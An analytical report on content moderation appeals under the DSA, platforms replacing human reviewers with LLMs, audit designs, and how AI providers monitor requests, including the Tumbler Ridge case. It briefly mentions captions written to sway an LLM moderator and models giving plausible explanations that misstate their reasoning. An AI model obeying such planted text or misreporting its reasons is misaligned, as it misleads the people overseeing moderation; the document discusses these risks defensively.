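Users can file an internal complaint about nearly any decision, including a demotion, a closed account or a refusal to remove something they reported. The platform must give reasons for its answer and tell the user about out-of-court settlement. The out-of-court bodies charge users little or nothing. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, charges the platform a fee for each case.

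Appeals Centre Europe took an average of 65 days to issue its decisions in the year to March 2026, according to its second *Transparency Report* (2026). That is too slow to help a news post, which gets most of its views soon after it is posted, but someone locked out of an account still benefits greatly from a correction after two months.

### Whether a person must read every complaint

Article 20 of the DSA requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and bars platforms from making those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means" (text as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman). It is less clear whether a person has to read each complaint. Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue in Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024) that the law does not require this. They point to the DSA's explanatory text,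 which calls for human review of complaint-handling "systems", and conclude that staff can supervise the process as a whole.

Griffin and Stallman also think that reading every complaint would be a bad use of people. Overworked reviewers tend to defer to software, so many would just confirm its decisions. They would rather have a smaller, better-paid group of experts check representative samples and use the findings to improve the software. They make an exception for people who lose a whole account, who they think should generally be able to reach a human.

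Their reading seems to conflict with Article 20, which bars software from deciding any complaint alone. Checking a sample of decisions also helps future users more than the person whose post is down today.

Having people review every appeal is more practical than it seems. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) counts 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. Spread over two years, that is about 226,000 a day. At the 133 reviews per person per day estimated earlier for Meta, about 1,700 people working every day could read them all. With weekends off, it would take about 2,400, which is fewer than TikTok alone had reviewing posts for the EU in early 2026. If a careful second look took five times as long as an ordinary review, all the platforms together would need about 12,000 people, which would be expensive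 but possible.

A second review helps most when the reviewer has more time, expertise or context than the first reviewer had. In October 2025, the European Commission provisionally found that Meta did not let Facebook and Instagram users challenge decisions effectively, because they could neither explain their appeals nor supply evidence. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports that the Commission has since made commitments from Meta legally binding. The decision gave Meta four months to add a text box and let users attach up to three files. Until Meta does so, a reviewer deciding an appeal about an ambiguous photograph may have little more information than the first reviewer had.

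### Why 30% is not the error rate

Platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million appealed decisions, or about 50 million. The people who appeal are not a random sample of those affected, so 30% cannot be taken as the error rate for all moderation decisions. Two hypothetical platforms show how little the reversal rate reveals about that error rate. On both, appeals staff reverse 90% of the wrong removals they see and mistakenly reverse 5% of the correct ones.

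| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Removals | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrong removals | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Appeals against wrong removals | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Appeals against correct removals | 27,000 | 27,000 |
| Reversals | 12,150 | 12,150 |
| Reversal rate | 31% | 31% |
| Real error rate | 10% | 40% |

Platforms A and B have the same reversal rate, although platform B makes four times as many mistakes. On platform A, users who did nothing wrong are four times as likely to appeal as those who broke a rule. On platform B, spammers appeal every decision, while many innocent users never open the notice or don't expect an appeal to work.

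Platform A's appeals also correct only 10,800 of its 100,000 wrong removals, or 11%. The other 1,350 reversals put rule-breaking posts back up, so one reversal in nine is a mistake. Still, appeals are an efficient way to use reviewers. On platform A, 31% of appealed removals are wrong, compared with 10% of all removals, so reviewers find about three times as many mistakes per hour on appeals as they would by rechecking removals at random.

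In practice, the share of decisions that users appeal is also small. At their late-2025 rate, the eight large platforms mentioned earlier would file about 2.5 billion statements of reasons in two years, and 165 million appeals would be less than 7% of that. The true share is probably lower, since the appeals include complaints about other platforms and about items left up. Estimating the error rate among the remaining 93% or more of decisions requires a random sample, because it can't be determined from the appeals.

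### Rulings with and without the evidence

Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026 and found about 12,400 eligible. It issued 10,285 rulings but reviewed the disputed content in only 2,907 of them. It overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 of those reviewed cases, or 59%.

The other 7,378 were default rulings. If a platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, the centre may rule for the user without judging whether the platform was right. Counting both kinds together would give users a success rate of 88%, but most of those wins came from cases in which nobody examined the evidence.

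| Dispute | Rulings after seeing the content | Share overturned | Default rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform left an item up | Over 2,100 | 63% | About 1,100 |
| Platform removed an item | Nearly 600 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| Platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% | About 5,000 |

The last column is partly an estimate from the rounded totals that Appeals Centre Europe gives for each kind of dispute.

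The largest group of rulings on the merits concerned posts that users had reported as hate speech and the platform had left up. The centre disagreed with the platform in 1,006 of these 1,433 cases, or 70%. The share of disagreements was 83% for TikTok, 74% for Instagram, 61% for Facebook and 58% for YouTube.

TikTok had left up all 291 of the posts in these disputes, and the centre thought it should have removed 83% of them. A BBC report that MyJoyOnline republished turned this into a claim that 83% of potential hate speech on TikTok "was not taken down". The figure doesn't measure how much hate speech TikTok misses. It also can't be used to rank the platforms, since different people may have brought different kinds of cases against each.

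Three organisations that campaign against hatred brought over 1,000 disputes about items left up, nearly half of all such disputes in which the centre saw the content. They won 68%. Because organisations like these know the rules and can choose their cases, the overturn rates are good evidence that platforms make certain mistakes repeatedly, for instance with Slovak posts attacking Roma people, but weak evidence of how common the mistakes are. Results also vary greatly by rule. The centre overturned 31% of decisions to leave up alleged misinformation, compared with 80% for suspected scams, although the scam figure comes from just 45 cases.

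The centre's finances give platforms some reason for suspicion. According to RTÉ's *Increase in complaints to Dublin-based social media appeals body*, it started with a grant from the trust that funds the Oversight Board and is now funded by platforms' fees. It earns a fee for each case, and users may bring more cases if they often win. But the centre sided with the platform in 41% of the cases it could examine, and in about two-thirds of the suspensions. The European Commission's figures for out-of-court bodies in the first half of 2025 were similar, with platforms losing 52% of closed cases.

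### Suspended accounts

People who lose an account can also lose income, years of photographs or contact with friends. Appeals Centre Europe began accepting disputes about account suspensions in June 2025 and had received more than 14,000 by March 2026. Over 5,000 were within its scope, but it saw the relevant content in fewer than 150 of them. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of the more than 4,600 eligible cases involving Facebook and Instagram.

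The centre asks for the last post that led to the suspension. It says platforms sometimes cannot find the post, sometimes send only the user's profile description, and sometimes argue that repeated sharing of suspect content falls outside the law on out-of-court disputes. Part of the trouble may be that one post often can't explain a suspension. Most of the eligible disputes involved alleged breaches of the platforms' account rules, and a fake account, for example, could post nothing but harmless pictures.

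Meta's penalty system adds to the difficulty. According to the Oversight Board's *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, Meta disables some accounts after a single "egregious" violation and others after they accumulate strikes, some of which it classes as "severe". The Board found the line between "severe" and "egregious" unclear and often contradictory. An outside reviewer would need the whole record, including the earlier posts, to judge a ban that followed several strikes.

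Most users who dispute a suspension currently get a default ruling, which the platform does not have to follow. Regulators, platforms and dispute bodies are negotiating common standards for these cases.

### What platforms do with the rulings

YouTube sent Appeals Centre Europe no original content during the centre's first ten months. The company told Courthouse News (*EU watchdog overturns social media giants in most user appeals*, 2025) that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards that European data protection law requires. The two have since signed a data-sharing agreement and YouTube has begun sending content, though it still maintains that comments are outside the DSA's scope. TikTok gave the BBC no statement on the record but said it engaged with the centre through meetings and emails. The BBC included no response from Meta to the centre's findings, but reported that Meta had often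 lifted bans when the BBC raised individual cases, a route open to very few people.

By August 2025, Meta had implemented around 100 adverse rulings, about half of those it had responded to, and TikTok had implemented 10 of the 20 it had responded to, according to the centre's first report (2025). The report's figures imply about 1,000 rulings against Facebook and Instagram by then, so Meta was known to have implemented only about one in ten. Many of the rulings were only weeks old, and Meta may have acted on more of them later.

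The second report gives no overall figure because the platforms don't supply consistent data. For the three campaigning organisations, the centre issued more than 1,000 decisions and knows of only a "handful" that platforms carried out. *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (Hughes, 2026) argues that the rulings are still useful because together they reveal recurring faults. Hughes runs the centre and so has an interest in the argument, but it is reasonable. A regulator that sees a platform lose the same kind of case hundreds of times has grounds to demand data on that rule, although the people who brought those cases may still find the posts online.

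### Who has a reason to complain

A person whose post is removed gets a notice and usually wants the post back, but when a platform leaves up a harmful post, there may be no one to complain. The author is content, the intended victim may not have seen it, and a person deceived by a scam may not yet realize it. Someone who does object has to go through more steps than the author of a removed post. On Facebook and Instagram in 2025, a user who wanted a post removed had to report it, have the report rejected, appeal and lose the appeal before Meta supplied the reference number that helps an out-of-court body find the post.

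Appeals about rejected reports can also achieve very little. Tumblr received 161 appeals over its decisions on past reports in the period that Automattic's *Report Appeals* covers. It approved none, rejected two and classed the other 159 as invalid. The lack of successful appeals may reflect a confusing form more than Tumblr's judgement.

This asymmetry can mislead a platform that judges its moderation by appeals. In the earlier example with two thresholds, raising the strict threshold reduced wrong removals by 90% but left up another 165,000 violating posts. Successful appeals against removals would fall about as steeply as wrong removals, while most of the additional violations would produce no complaint, so the platform would appear to have improved with no downside.

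Appeals Centre Europe has the opposite imbalance, with nearly 5,000 eligible disputes about items left up and around 2,000 about items removed. Organised groups account for much of the imbalance. After a Champions League match in March 2026, the organisation Vigilia Tech submitted hundreds of disputes about racist abuse of players on Instagram. The centre had reviewed 20 of them by the time of its report and ruled against Meta in all 20. Such organisations can complain when nobody else does, if they know what to look for, but they will seldom see a threat in a private group or abuse of someone with no organisation behind them.

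Platforms also influence who appeals by how they tell users about their rights. In August 2025, 36% of respondents to Appeals Centre Europe's survey had learned of the centre from a platform. The centre attributes its large number of Facebook and Instagram cases partly to Meta's clear notices. TikTok showed the information to users whose reports failed in small grey text at the bottom of the screen. A platform that hides the route to appeal will tend to have fewer disputes, however many mistakes it makes.

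### Changing a rule through one case

Meta makes mistakes faster than the Oversight Board can correct them one by one, so the Board selects a few cases that expose a wider problem, rules on each and recommends changes to Meta's policies or software. Meta can also apply a ruling to copies of the post. In *Oversight Board Selects Case on Breast Cancer Symptoms and Nudity* (2020), for example, Meta promised to look for identical posts in a similar context and act on them where it had the technical and operational capacity.

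In that case, Instagram's software removed a post about breast cancer symptoms because it showed nudity, although Meta's policy allowed nudity for breast cancer awareness. Meta restored the post after the Board selected the case. The Board still ruled on it, and in January 2021 recommended that Meta improve its software's detection of text over images, since the words often show that a picture of a breast is medical.

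Meta introduced the improvement on Instagram in July 2021. In the 30 days from 25 February 2023, it helped send 2,500 more posts to human reviewers instead of removing them automatically, according to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* (2025). If that month was typical, the change affects about 30,000 posts a year. It also adds little work, since one person working at Meta's average rate could review a month's worth of these posts in 19 days. The 2,500 figure is Meta's own and counts posts sent for review, so reviewers may still have removed some of them.

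The improvement did not solve the problem. Meta's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content Bundle* (2025) concerns fifteen more awareness posts that Meta had removed from Facebook and Instagram, including illustrations of symptoms and pictures of mastectomy scars. Meta conceded that the removals were wrong only after the Oversight Board raised the cases. Better text recognition can't help much with pictures that contain no text. In the original case, the Board had also asked Meta to publish how many automated removals it reversed after human review, broken down by rule. In the third quarter of 2023, Meta was still working out how to count them, according to the Board.

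A platform can learn from appeals without waiting for the Board, but it has to connect them to the software that made the mistake. Meta once added a harmless cartoon to a bank of prohibited images, and its software then removed copies of it. The Verge Today's *Meta facebook oversight board decisions automated image takedowns extremist groups* reports that 215 people appealed and 98% of them won. Meta restored their posts one at a time, but left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took up the case.

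Having an expert recheck any image after five straight reversals could have caught this mistake much sooner. If 30% of appeals normally succeed and the decisions are independent, the chance that the first five appeals about one image all succeed is about one in 400. Correcting the entry would also protect users who never appealed.

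## Handing reviewers' decisions to language models

When the pandemic began in March 2020, YouTube sent many of its reviewers home and let software remove more videos without a human decision. Successful appeals jumped, which gave the company an idea of how many mistakes the reviewers had been preventing. The software consisted of classifiers much older than today's large language models, so its error rates are out of date. The episode is still useful because YouTube took people out of the process quickly and published what happened to removals and appeals.

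### YouTube without most of its reviewers

YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) says the company could either limit enforcement to what its remaining reviewers could check, which would keep accuracy high but leave more harmful videos up, or let software remove more videos, knowing that some would be harmless. YouTube chose to remove more, and accepted even lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety.

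The figures below come from Android Central's *YouTube removed nearly 6 million videos for violations in a three-month period*, Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

| Quarter | Videos removed | Appeals | Videos reinstated | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
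| October to December 2019 | 5.9 million | 109,000 | 23,000 | 22% |
| January to March 2020 | 6.1 million | 166,000 | 41,000 | 25% |
| April to June 2020 | 11.4 million | 325,000 | 161,000 | 50% |

The 2019 row is the least certain because Google later corrected its appeal and reinstatement data for that quarter. Some appeals also fall in the quarter after the removal.

Users appealed nearly the same share of removals in both quarters of 2020, 2.7% and then 2.9%, but their appeals succeeded twice as often in the later one. This suggests that the error rate rose sharply. It could have risen by more or less than the success rate did, because YouTube had also stopped issuing strikes for most removals that no person had reviewed. Users have less reason to appeal when they don't receive a strike.

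The 161,000 reinstated videos were probably a small share of those wrongly removed. Each quarter, YouTube's reviewers normally cleared millions of videos that software had wrongly flagged. If two million such videos came down between April and June, appeals restored only 8% of them. YouTube didn't publish the number, but Nieman Lab (2020) quotes a Financial Times report that a "significant proportion" of the removed videos broke no rules.

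Software was the first to flag about 90% of the videos that YouTube removed in late 2019, and 95% in the second quarter of 2020, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). Reviewers normally judged what software flagged, although Android Central took the 2019 figure to mean that no person had been involved. The big change in 2020 was in who made the decision, and this widely quoted statistic barely reflected it because it measures only how videos were first flagged.

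By September 2020, YouTube was bringing reviewers back. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, told the Financial Times that people's decisions "tend to be more nuanced" on hate speech, medical misinformation and harassment (quoted in Low, 2020). YouTube also needed reviewers' decisions to train its software.

### What an LLM reviewer does differently

An LLM can read the written policy along with the post, the conversation around it and notes about local slang. It can then return a decision, the clause it applied and a reason, whereas a classifier returns only a score.

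A platform can therefore change a rule by editing the model's instructions. During the racist emoji attacks of 2021, for example, an employee could have added a sentence about those emojis and had it apply to the next comment.

With little extra computation, an LLM can also add a sentence explaining each decision, which would have helped with the wrongly removed Urdu news report. Auditors should still check these explanations, because a model can give a plausible reason that doesn't describe what led to its decision.

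Speed also has a drawback, because a badly worded instruction to a single model affects every relevant decision at once. If a platform sent the same instruction to 15,000 reviewers, some would misread it, some would ignore it and a few would ask what it means. A platform should therefore test each edit to the instructions on old, labelled posts before using it. It also has to test the model on posts that contain text meant to influence it, such as a caption claiming that a moderator has already approved the picture.

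### A design with escalation and audit

Suppose a platform uses an LLM to decide a million review items a day and wants to estimate how likely each decision is to be right. The model's stated confidence may be unreliable, so the platform can instead run the model several times, or run two different models, and check how often the answers agree. It then uses human labels to work out how often decisions at each level of agreement are correct.

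The platform sends people the 10% of items the model is least certain about and lets the model's other 900,000 decisions stand. It also sends people every case with severe consequences, however confident the model appears. Meta, for example, says people will keep a key role in appeals over disabled accounts and in reports to law enforcement.

Each day, people also label a random 5,000 of the 900,000 items the model decides automatically, without seeing its answers. If they find 150 mistakes, the model's error rate is about 3%, with a margin of half a percentage point. Escalations and this audit together require 105,000 reviews a day. At 133 reviews per person, that takes about 790 people, compared with 7,500 to review the whole queue.

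The overall error rate can hide a serious failure. If 5% of the automatic decisions are removals, half of those are wrong, and every decision to leave a post up is right, the error rate is only 2.5%. The platform therefore needs separate samples of removals and of posts left up, and separate samples for each language. If Latvian makes up 0.1% of the queue, the daily audit will include about five Latvian posts, but estimating a 3% error rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,100 posts.

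### Meta's change from 2025 to 2026

Meta first used LLMs to shorten review queues. In May 2025, its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) said Meta was removing items from the queues when an LLM was highly confident that they broke no rule. Reviewers could then spend more time on likely violations, but when an LLM wrongly clears a post, an appeal is unlikely to reveal the mistake. Meta also said that LLMs were beginning to do better than people in "select policy areas", which it did not name.

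In December 2025 Meta reported that LLMs had outperformed both its existing software and its reviewers at detecting accounts that impersonated celebrities. It planned to move to the new models "over the next few years" and to need less human review in areas that were easy to automate.

The March 2026 announcement set a condition. Meta would deploy the systems across its apps "once we've seen them consistently perform better than our current methods", and would rely less on outside contractors. It also gave results from early tests:

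- The systems stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught.
- User reports about the most impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80%.
- The systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes.
- Views of advertisements with scams and other serious violations fell by 7%.

Of these results, the solicitation one comes closest to testing reviewers' ordinary work. The others mostly concern fraud, where software can combine signals that a person looking at one post would miss, such as a login from a new place followed by a changed password. Success there is a good reason to use LLMs against fraud, but much weaker evidence that they can tell whether a joke is racist or is making fun of racists.

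By June 2026, three months later, the change was much further along than "the next few years" suggested. The Financial Times reported that LLMs had replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review, and that Meta planned to cut human review of certain types of content by over 90% by the end of the year. iFeng's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026) attributes these figures to four people familiar with the plan. It dates the change to 2026, while The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates it to 2025.

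The sources told the newspaper that Meta could save billions of dollars a year. Meta denied that cost was the reason and pointed to quality. It said that in tests since March, LLMs had made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. Ekonomichna Pravda's *Facebook прискорює заміну людської модерації штучним інтелектом* describes these tests as preliminary.

One Meta insider said the models still removed or hid harmless posts and were rolled out too fast for the amount of oversight, according to The Decoder. Critics inside the company considered its performance metrics inadequate, heise online reports, but Meta disputes this.

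*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) summarises further complaints that the Guardian published in November. Employees described "skeleton teams", some with half or two-thirds of their former staff, and systems that missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English. One employee had tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Meta denied that its moderation was dysfunctional, repeated the 13% and 10% figures and said that users could appeal.

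*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) also reports that the monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's services in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the earlier rate. However, the group can only count cases it learns about, and more people may have started reporting to it. The count also doesn't show whether an LLM made the decisions. The employees' accounts are also limited, because people whose teams are shrinking see the failures up close but may not see the whole system. Their accounts still indicate where to look for failures, and Meta's averages don't rule those failures out.

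### What "13% fewer mistakes" leaves open

Meta does not seem to have published the test posts, the languages and rules they covered, who decided the correct answers, or which kinds of mistakes became rarer. Without these details, the two percentages could reflect very different results.

Suppose people review 1,000 posts, of which 200 break a rule. They find 150 of the violations, miss 50 and wrongly remove 50 harmless posts, for a total of 100 mistakes. An LLM that finds 10% more violations catches 165 and misses 35. If it makes 13% fewer mistakes overall, or 87, then 52 of them are wrong removals, two more than people made. Meta's wording could also mean that only wrong removals count as mistakes, in which case they would fall from 50 to about 44.

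An average can also hide a decline in accuracy in some languages. Suppose human reviewers make 90 mistakes on English posts and 10 on posts in other languages. If the LLM makes 72 mistakes in English and 15 in the others, the total is again 87, but mistakes have fallen by 20% in English and risen by 50% in the other languages. Meta's figures and the employees' complaints about languages other than English could therefore both be right.

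### TikTok's smaller review staff

TikTok has cut its reviewing staff for the EU by 41%. Meanwhile, automation's share of the videos TikTok removed worldwide rose from 87% in the last quarter of 2025 to 97% in the first quarter of 2026.

TikTok has published more about the results than Meta has. It says 97.6% of its automated decisions in the EU in late 2025 were correct. If that rate had applied worldwide in early 2026, software would have wrongly removed about 4.3 million videos in the quarter, but TikTok reinstated 8.8 million. The accuracy rate and the reinstatement count cover different places and periods, and some reinstatements may concern earlier removals or human decisions. TikTok should still explain why it reinstated about twice as many videos as its accuracy rate implies.

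These figures also don't separate LLMs from older classifiers and hash matching. Rising automation may mean that LLMs took over reviewers' work, that classifiers removed more at upload, or that reviewers now look at fewer borderline posts. Researchers could tell these apart only if TikTok published how many items people reviewed before and after the cuts, including those they left up.

### How much depends on the model

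Pinterest's tests, described earlier, are a useful comparison because Pinterest used other companies' models and published how they differed. In one policy area, Gemini 3.1 Pro's catch rate for violations was 18 percentage points higher than Claude Opus 4.6's when both applied the same policy. Among 10,000 posts that broke the rule, Gemini would catch about 1,800 more than Claude.

A platform can't assume that a test of one LLM applies to the next. Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation but told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark, according to The Decoder. The model that made 13% fewer mistakes isn't named in the published summaries. If it was Gemini, Meta would have to repeat the comparison with Muse Spark before relying on the result. Later versions would need the same test, because a new release may do better on average but worse on a particular rule.

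Overall scores also show little about how well a model handles dialect and irony. Older classifiers struggled with satire, and LLMs should do better because they can use more context. A direct test would use pairs of posts in which one detail changes the right answer. One pair might be a threat and a news report quoting it. Another might be a slur aimed at someone and the same slur used by a member of the group about himself. The test could also include pairs in which the answer should stay the same, such as the same insult in standard and Maghrebi Arabic. Fluent speakers would have to write and label the posts, because translation would lose many of the features that cause mistakes.

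### Learning from the people the model replaces

Meta trains its LLMs partly on past decisions by human reviewers, which can make a model better than the average reviewer. Reviewers get tired and press the wrong button, but on different posts, so a model that learns from thousands of reviewers can average out many of these mistakes. It won't correct a misunderstanding that most reviewers share.

Suppose a typical reviewer makes 100 mistakes on a set of posts. Of these, 60 are individual slips and 40 are misreadings that nearly all reviewers share, such as treating a harmless regional expression as a slur. An LLM trained on reviewers' decisions makes 47 slips and repeats all 40 misreadings, for a total of 87 mistakes, or 13% fewer. The whole improvement comes from fewer slips, so people who use that regional expression have it mistaken for a slur as often as before.

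The result also depends on who supplies the correct answers. If the test uses the majority decision of ordinary reviewers, the 40 shared misreadings count as correct. The reviewer then appears to make 60 mistakes and the LLM 47, an improvement of 22%. Experts who know the region would count those misreadings as mistakes and find an improvement of 13%.

Replacing the reviewers makes shared mistakes harder to discover. A reviewer may learn from the news or a colleague that an ordinary word has become an insult, and start to decide differently. With a model, someone has to notice the change and then edit the instructions or add new examples. Many new human decisions will then come from escalations and appeals. Meta's training data already includes decisions from appeals, according to heise online. But a post that the model misjudges with high confidence never gets escalated, and a harmful post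 that it leaves up seldom leads to an appeal. The model's high-confidence mistakes are therefore the least likely to enter its training data.

If the AI that helps Meta measure prevalence makes the same mistakes as the moderating model, the published figures can hide a growing problem. Suppose a sample of 100,000 views includes 100 views of hateful posts, and 40 of those are of posts using a coded insult that neither model recognises. True prevalence is 0.10%, but the platform reports 0.06%. If views of the coded insult then double, true prevalence rises to 0.14%, but the platform still reports 0.06%. Its moderation appears stable, so readers of the figures have no reason to look for the insult.

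Using a different company's model for measurement would help if the two models made different mistakes. But they may make the same ones, since developers train many models on similar text, and a platform may fine-tune both on the same past decisions.

### Whether fewer, better human labels are enough

A defender of the change can reply that, to detect these problems, a platform needs only a small number of careful human decisions on randomly chosen posts, not millions of hurried ones. Griffin and Stallman proposed something similar for complaints. Reviewing fewer posts by hand would also spare many people from watching disturbing material all day.

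The arithmetic supports this reply for worldwide figures. At the usual pace, about 12 people can label 100,000 random views in a quarter, which is enough to estimate a prevalence of 0.1% reasonably well. If three experts label every view separately and each takes five times as long, the same work needs about 180 people, just over 1% of the 15,000 reviewers Meta has reported.

Separate estimates for 80 languages would require about 14,500 people, nearly the whole workforce. Sampling risky posts more often could reduce that to around 2,400, if it saved as many labels as in the earlier example. A platform could then replace most of its reviewers and still check every language properly. But it would need far more than a token group of experts, including many who speak languages that now have only a few reviewers.

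The experts should also work without seeing the model's answers, and the platform should keep their labels out of the model's training data. Otherwise, the model may do better on the test than it does on other posts. Even then, a sample of 100,000 views will usually miss a mistake that affects one view in a million, so the platform would still need appeals and reports from outside groups to find rare but severe failures.

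Meta says that experts will design, train, oversee and evaluate its systems, and that it will strengthen its internal workforce. This fits the defence well, but the employees' account of teams cut to half their former size does not, unless the cuts affected only routine work. Meta could resolve this by publishing how many people label its test samples, in which languages, and how often they disagree with the LLM.

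In a fair test, the platform would send the same random posts to the LLM, ordinary reviewers and a panel of experts, and publish missed violations and wrong removals for each language and rule. It would repeat the test every six months with new posts, including some that use recent slang, and compare the experts' estimate of how common violations are with the model's. If the two estimates stayed close, even in less widely used languages and after slang changed, a small group of experts would be enough to check the model. A growing gap would mean that the model was missing changes that people could still recognise. The platform has to start this test while it still employs ordinary reviewers, because it can't measure their accuracy on new posts after they have left.

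## Reviewing AI requests with the same methods

Companies that run AI models already check requests roughly as Meta plans to check posts. Software scans nearly everything, and people read only some of what it flags. Each item to review is a user's request together with the model's answer. Usually only the user sees this exchange, so several of the platforms' methods need changing and a few don't work at all.

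### How providers check requests in 2026

OpenAI looks for misuse of ChatGPT with classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching, blocklists and other tools, according to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). When these tools flag an account or conversation, trained staff assess it alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the case as low risk, ban the user or send the case for deeper investigation. People may not see every flag, though this description suggests they do. In *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated in May 2026, the company says only that its team "may review flagged content". Neither document gives the number of flags or reviews, so outsiders can't calculate the share of conversations that people review, even among those flagged.

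Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models send requests through an API, an interface for software. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of these requests and the answers for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure. Both companies let some customers with confidential data opt out of storage or human review.

| Arrangement | What the provider keeps to check for abuse | Whether its staff can read it |
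|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | Requests and answers, usually for up to 30 days | Yes, if flagged |
| OpenAI, Zero Data Retention or Modified Abuse Monitoring | No requests or answers | No |
| OpenAI, Private Retention | Encrypted requests and answers | Only if the law requires it |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | Requests and answers that classifiers flag | Yes |
| Microsoft, default | Some flagged requests and answers | Yes, with a manager's approval |
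| Microsoft, modified abuse monitoring | No requests or answers | No |

As the one exception that applies to all customers, OpenAI keeps any image that software flags as possible child sexual abuse so that a person can review it. It can also impose Safety Retention on an exempt customer when it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk.

Microsoft monitors for patterns of abuse as well as single violations, and it gives a customer a higher score when harmful content is frequent or severe, or when repeated attempts to defeat the safeguards suggest intent. An LLM normally reviews a sample of the flagged exchanges, and a person steps in when the LLM's confidence is too low or it isn't available. If Microsoft confirms abuse, it emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access.

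Microsoft says that only customers managed by its account teams or in an eligible programme can apply for modified monitoring, which turns off human review. Large AI customers can thus obtain less review, whereas Meta's cross-check programme gave prominent users more. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human review. Automated checks can continue, and if they find signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may ask the customer to turn human review back on. OpenAI makes its exempt customers responsible for their own users' behaviour, so part of the moderation passes to companies that may have no reviewers.

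In 2026, Anthropic began requiring business customers to accept 30-day data retention to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a different approach, called Private Safety Processing. Automated systems compare related exchanges, which stay in the customer's own storage or under encryption keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI learns the category and severity of an alert but not what anyone wrote.

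This protects confidential material from OpenAI's staff, but it also keeps them from checking whether an alert was right. A customer that appeals can choose to share the content, which only an innocent customer has good reason to do.

Anthropic also has a tool called Clio, described in 2024, that lets staff study how people use Claude without reading their conversations. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Anthropic discards groups that come from too few users and has a model check the descriptions for private information. Staff then see a map of topics and their sizes. In one case, Clio revealed a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules.

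Clio finds misuse that forms a pattern, including kinds that nobody thought to build a classifier for. But the minimum group size that protects privacy also hides a dangerous conversation that resembles no other, so a provider still needs people to read individual cases.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT user in British Columbia who had described scenes of gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report based on anonymous sources and summarised in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. OpenAI banned the account but did not notify the police. On 10 February 2026 the 18-year-old user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, six of them at the secondary school, and then herself. About 25 others were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged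 Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

The classifier flagged the case for human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to warn anyone. They decided that she had broken the rules and banned her. OpenAI would warn someone only if there was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and it found that the conversations did not show one, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). The company said it tries not to refer too many people to the police, because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and referrals raise privacy concerns.

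An invented example shows why that concern is reasonable. Suppose a provider bans 10,000 accounts a year over violent content, and ten of those users will go on to attack someone. A strict referral rule picks out five of the ten, along with 20 other people. A looser rule picks out eight, along with 1,000 others. Better classifiers would not settle whether warning police about three more attackers justifies sending them to 980 more people who would have hurt nobody.

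OpenAI has since moved towards the looser rule. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, set out the changes in a letter to Canada's minister for AI on 26 February. Reviewers can now refer a user to police even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the banned account to police if it discovered the account under the new rules.

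O'Leary also wrote that the company had begun refining its criteria with outside experts several months earlier. If the new criteria were in force before 10 February, rechecking the accounts banned under the old ones might have returned this case to reviewers in time. She doesn't mention any recheck. Platforms also have to decide whether to recheck old cases when they change a threshold, but it usually matters less for them because an old post has lost most of its audience by then. A person who was dangerous in June may still be dangerous in February.

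The ban also failed to keep the user off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but the company learned of her second account only after her name became public. O'Leary promised to improve that system, periodically reassess the thresholds for flagging violence, and set up direct contacts with Canadian police. OpenAI had no such contact when it met a provincial official on 11 February about possibly opening an office in Canada, and it asked the next day how to reach the national police, the RCMP. According to the province's account in Global News' *Federal government raises concerns over OpenAI safety measures after B.C. tragedy* (2026), OpenAI did not tell any member of the government that it might have evidence about the shooting.

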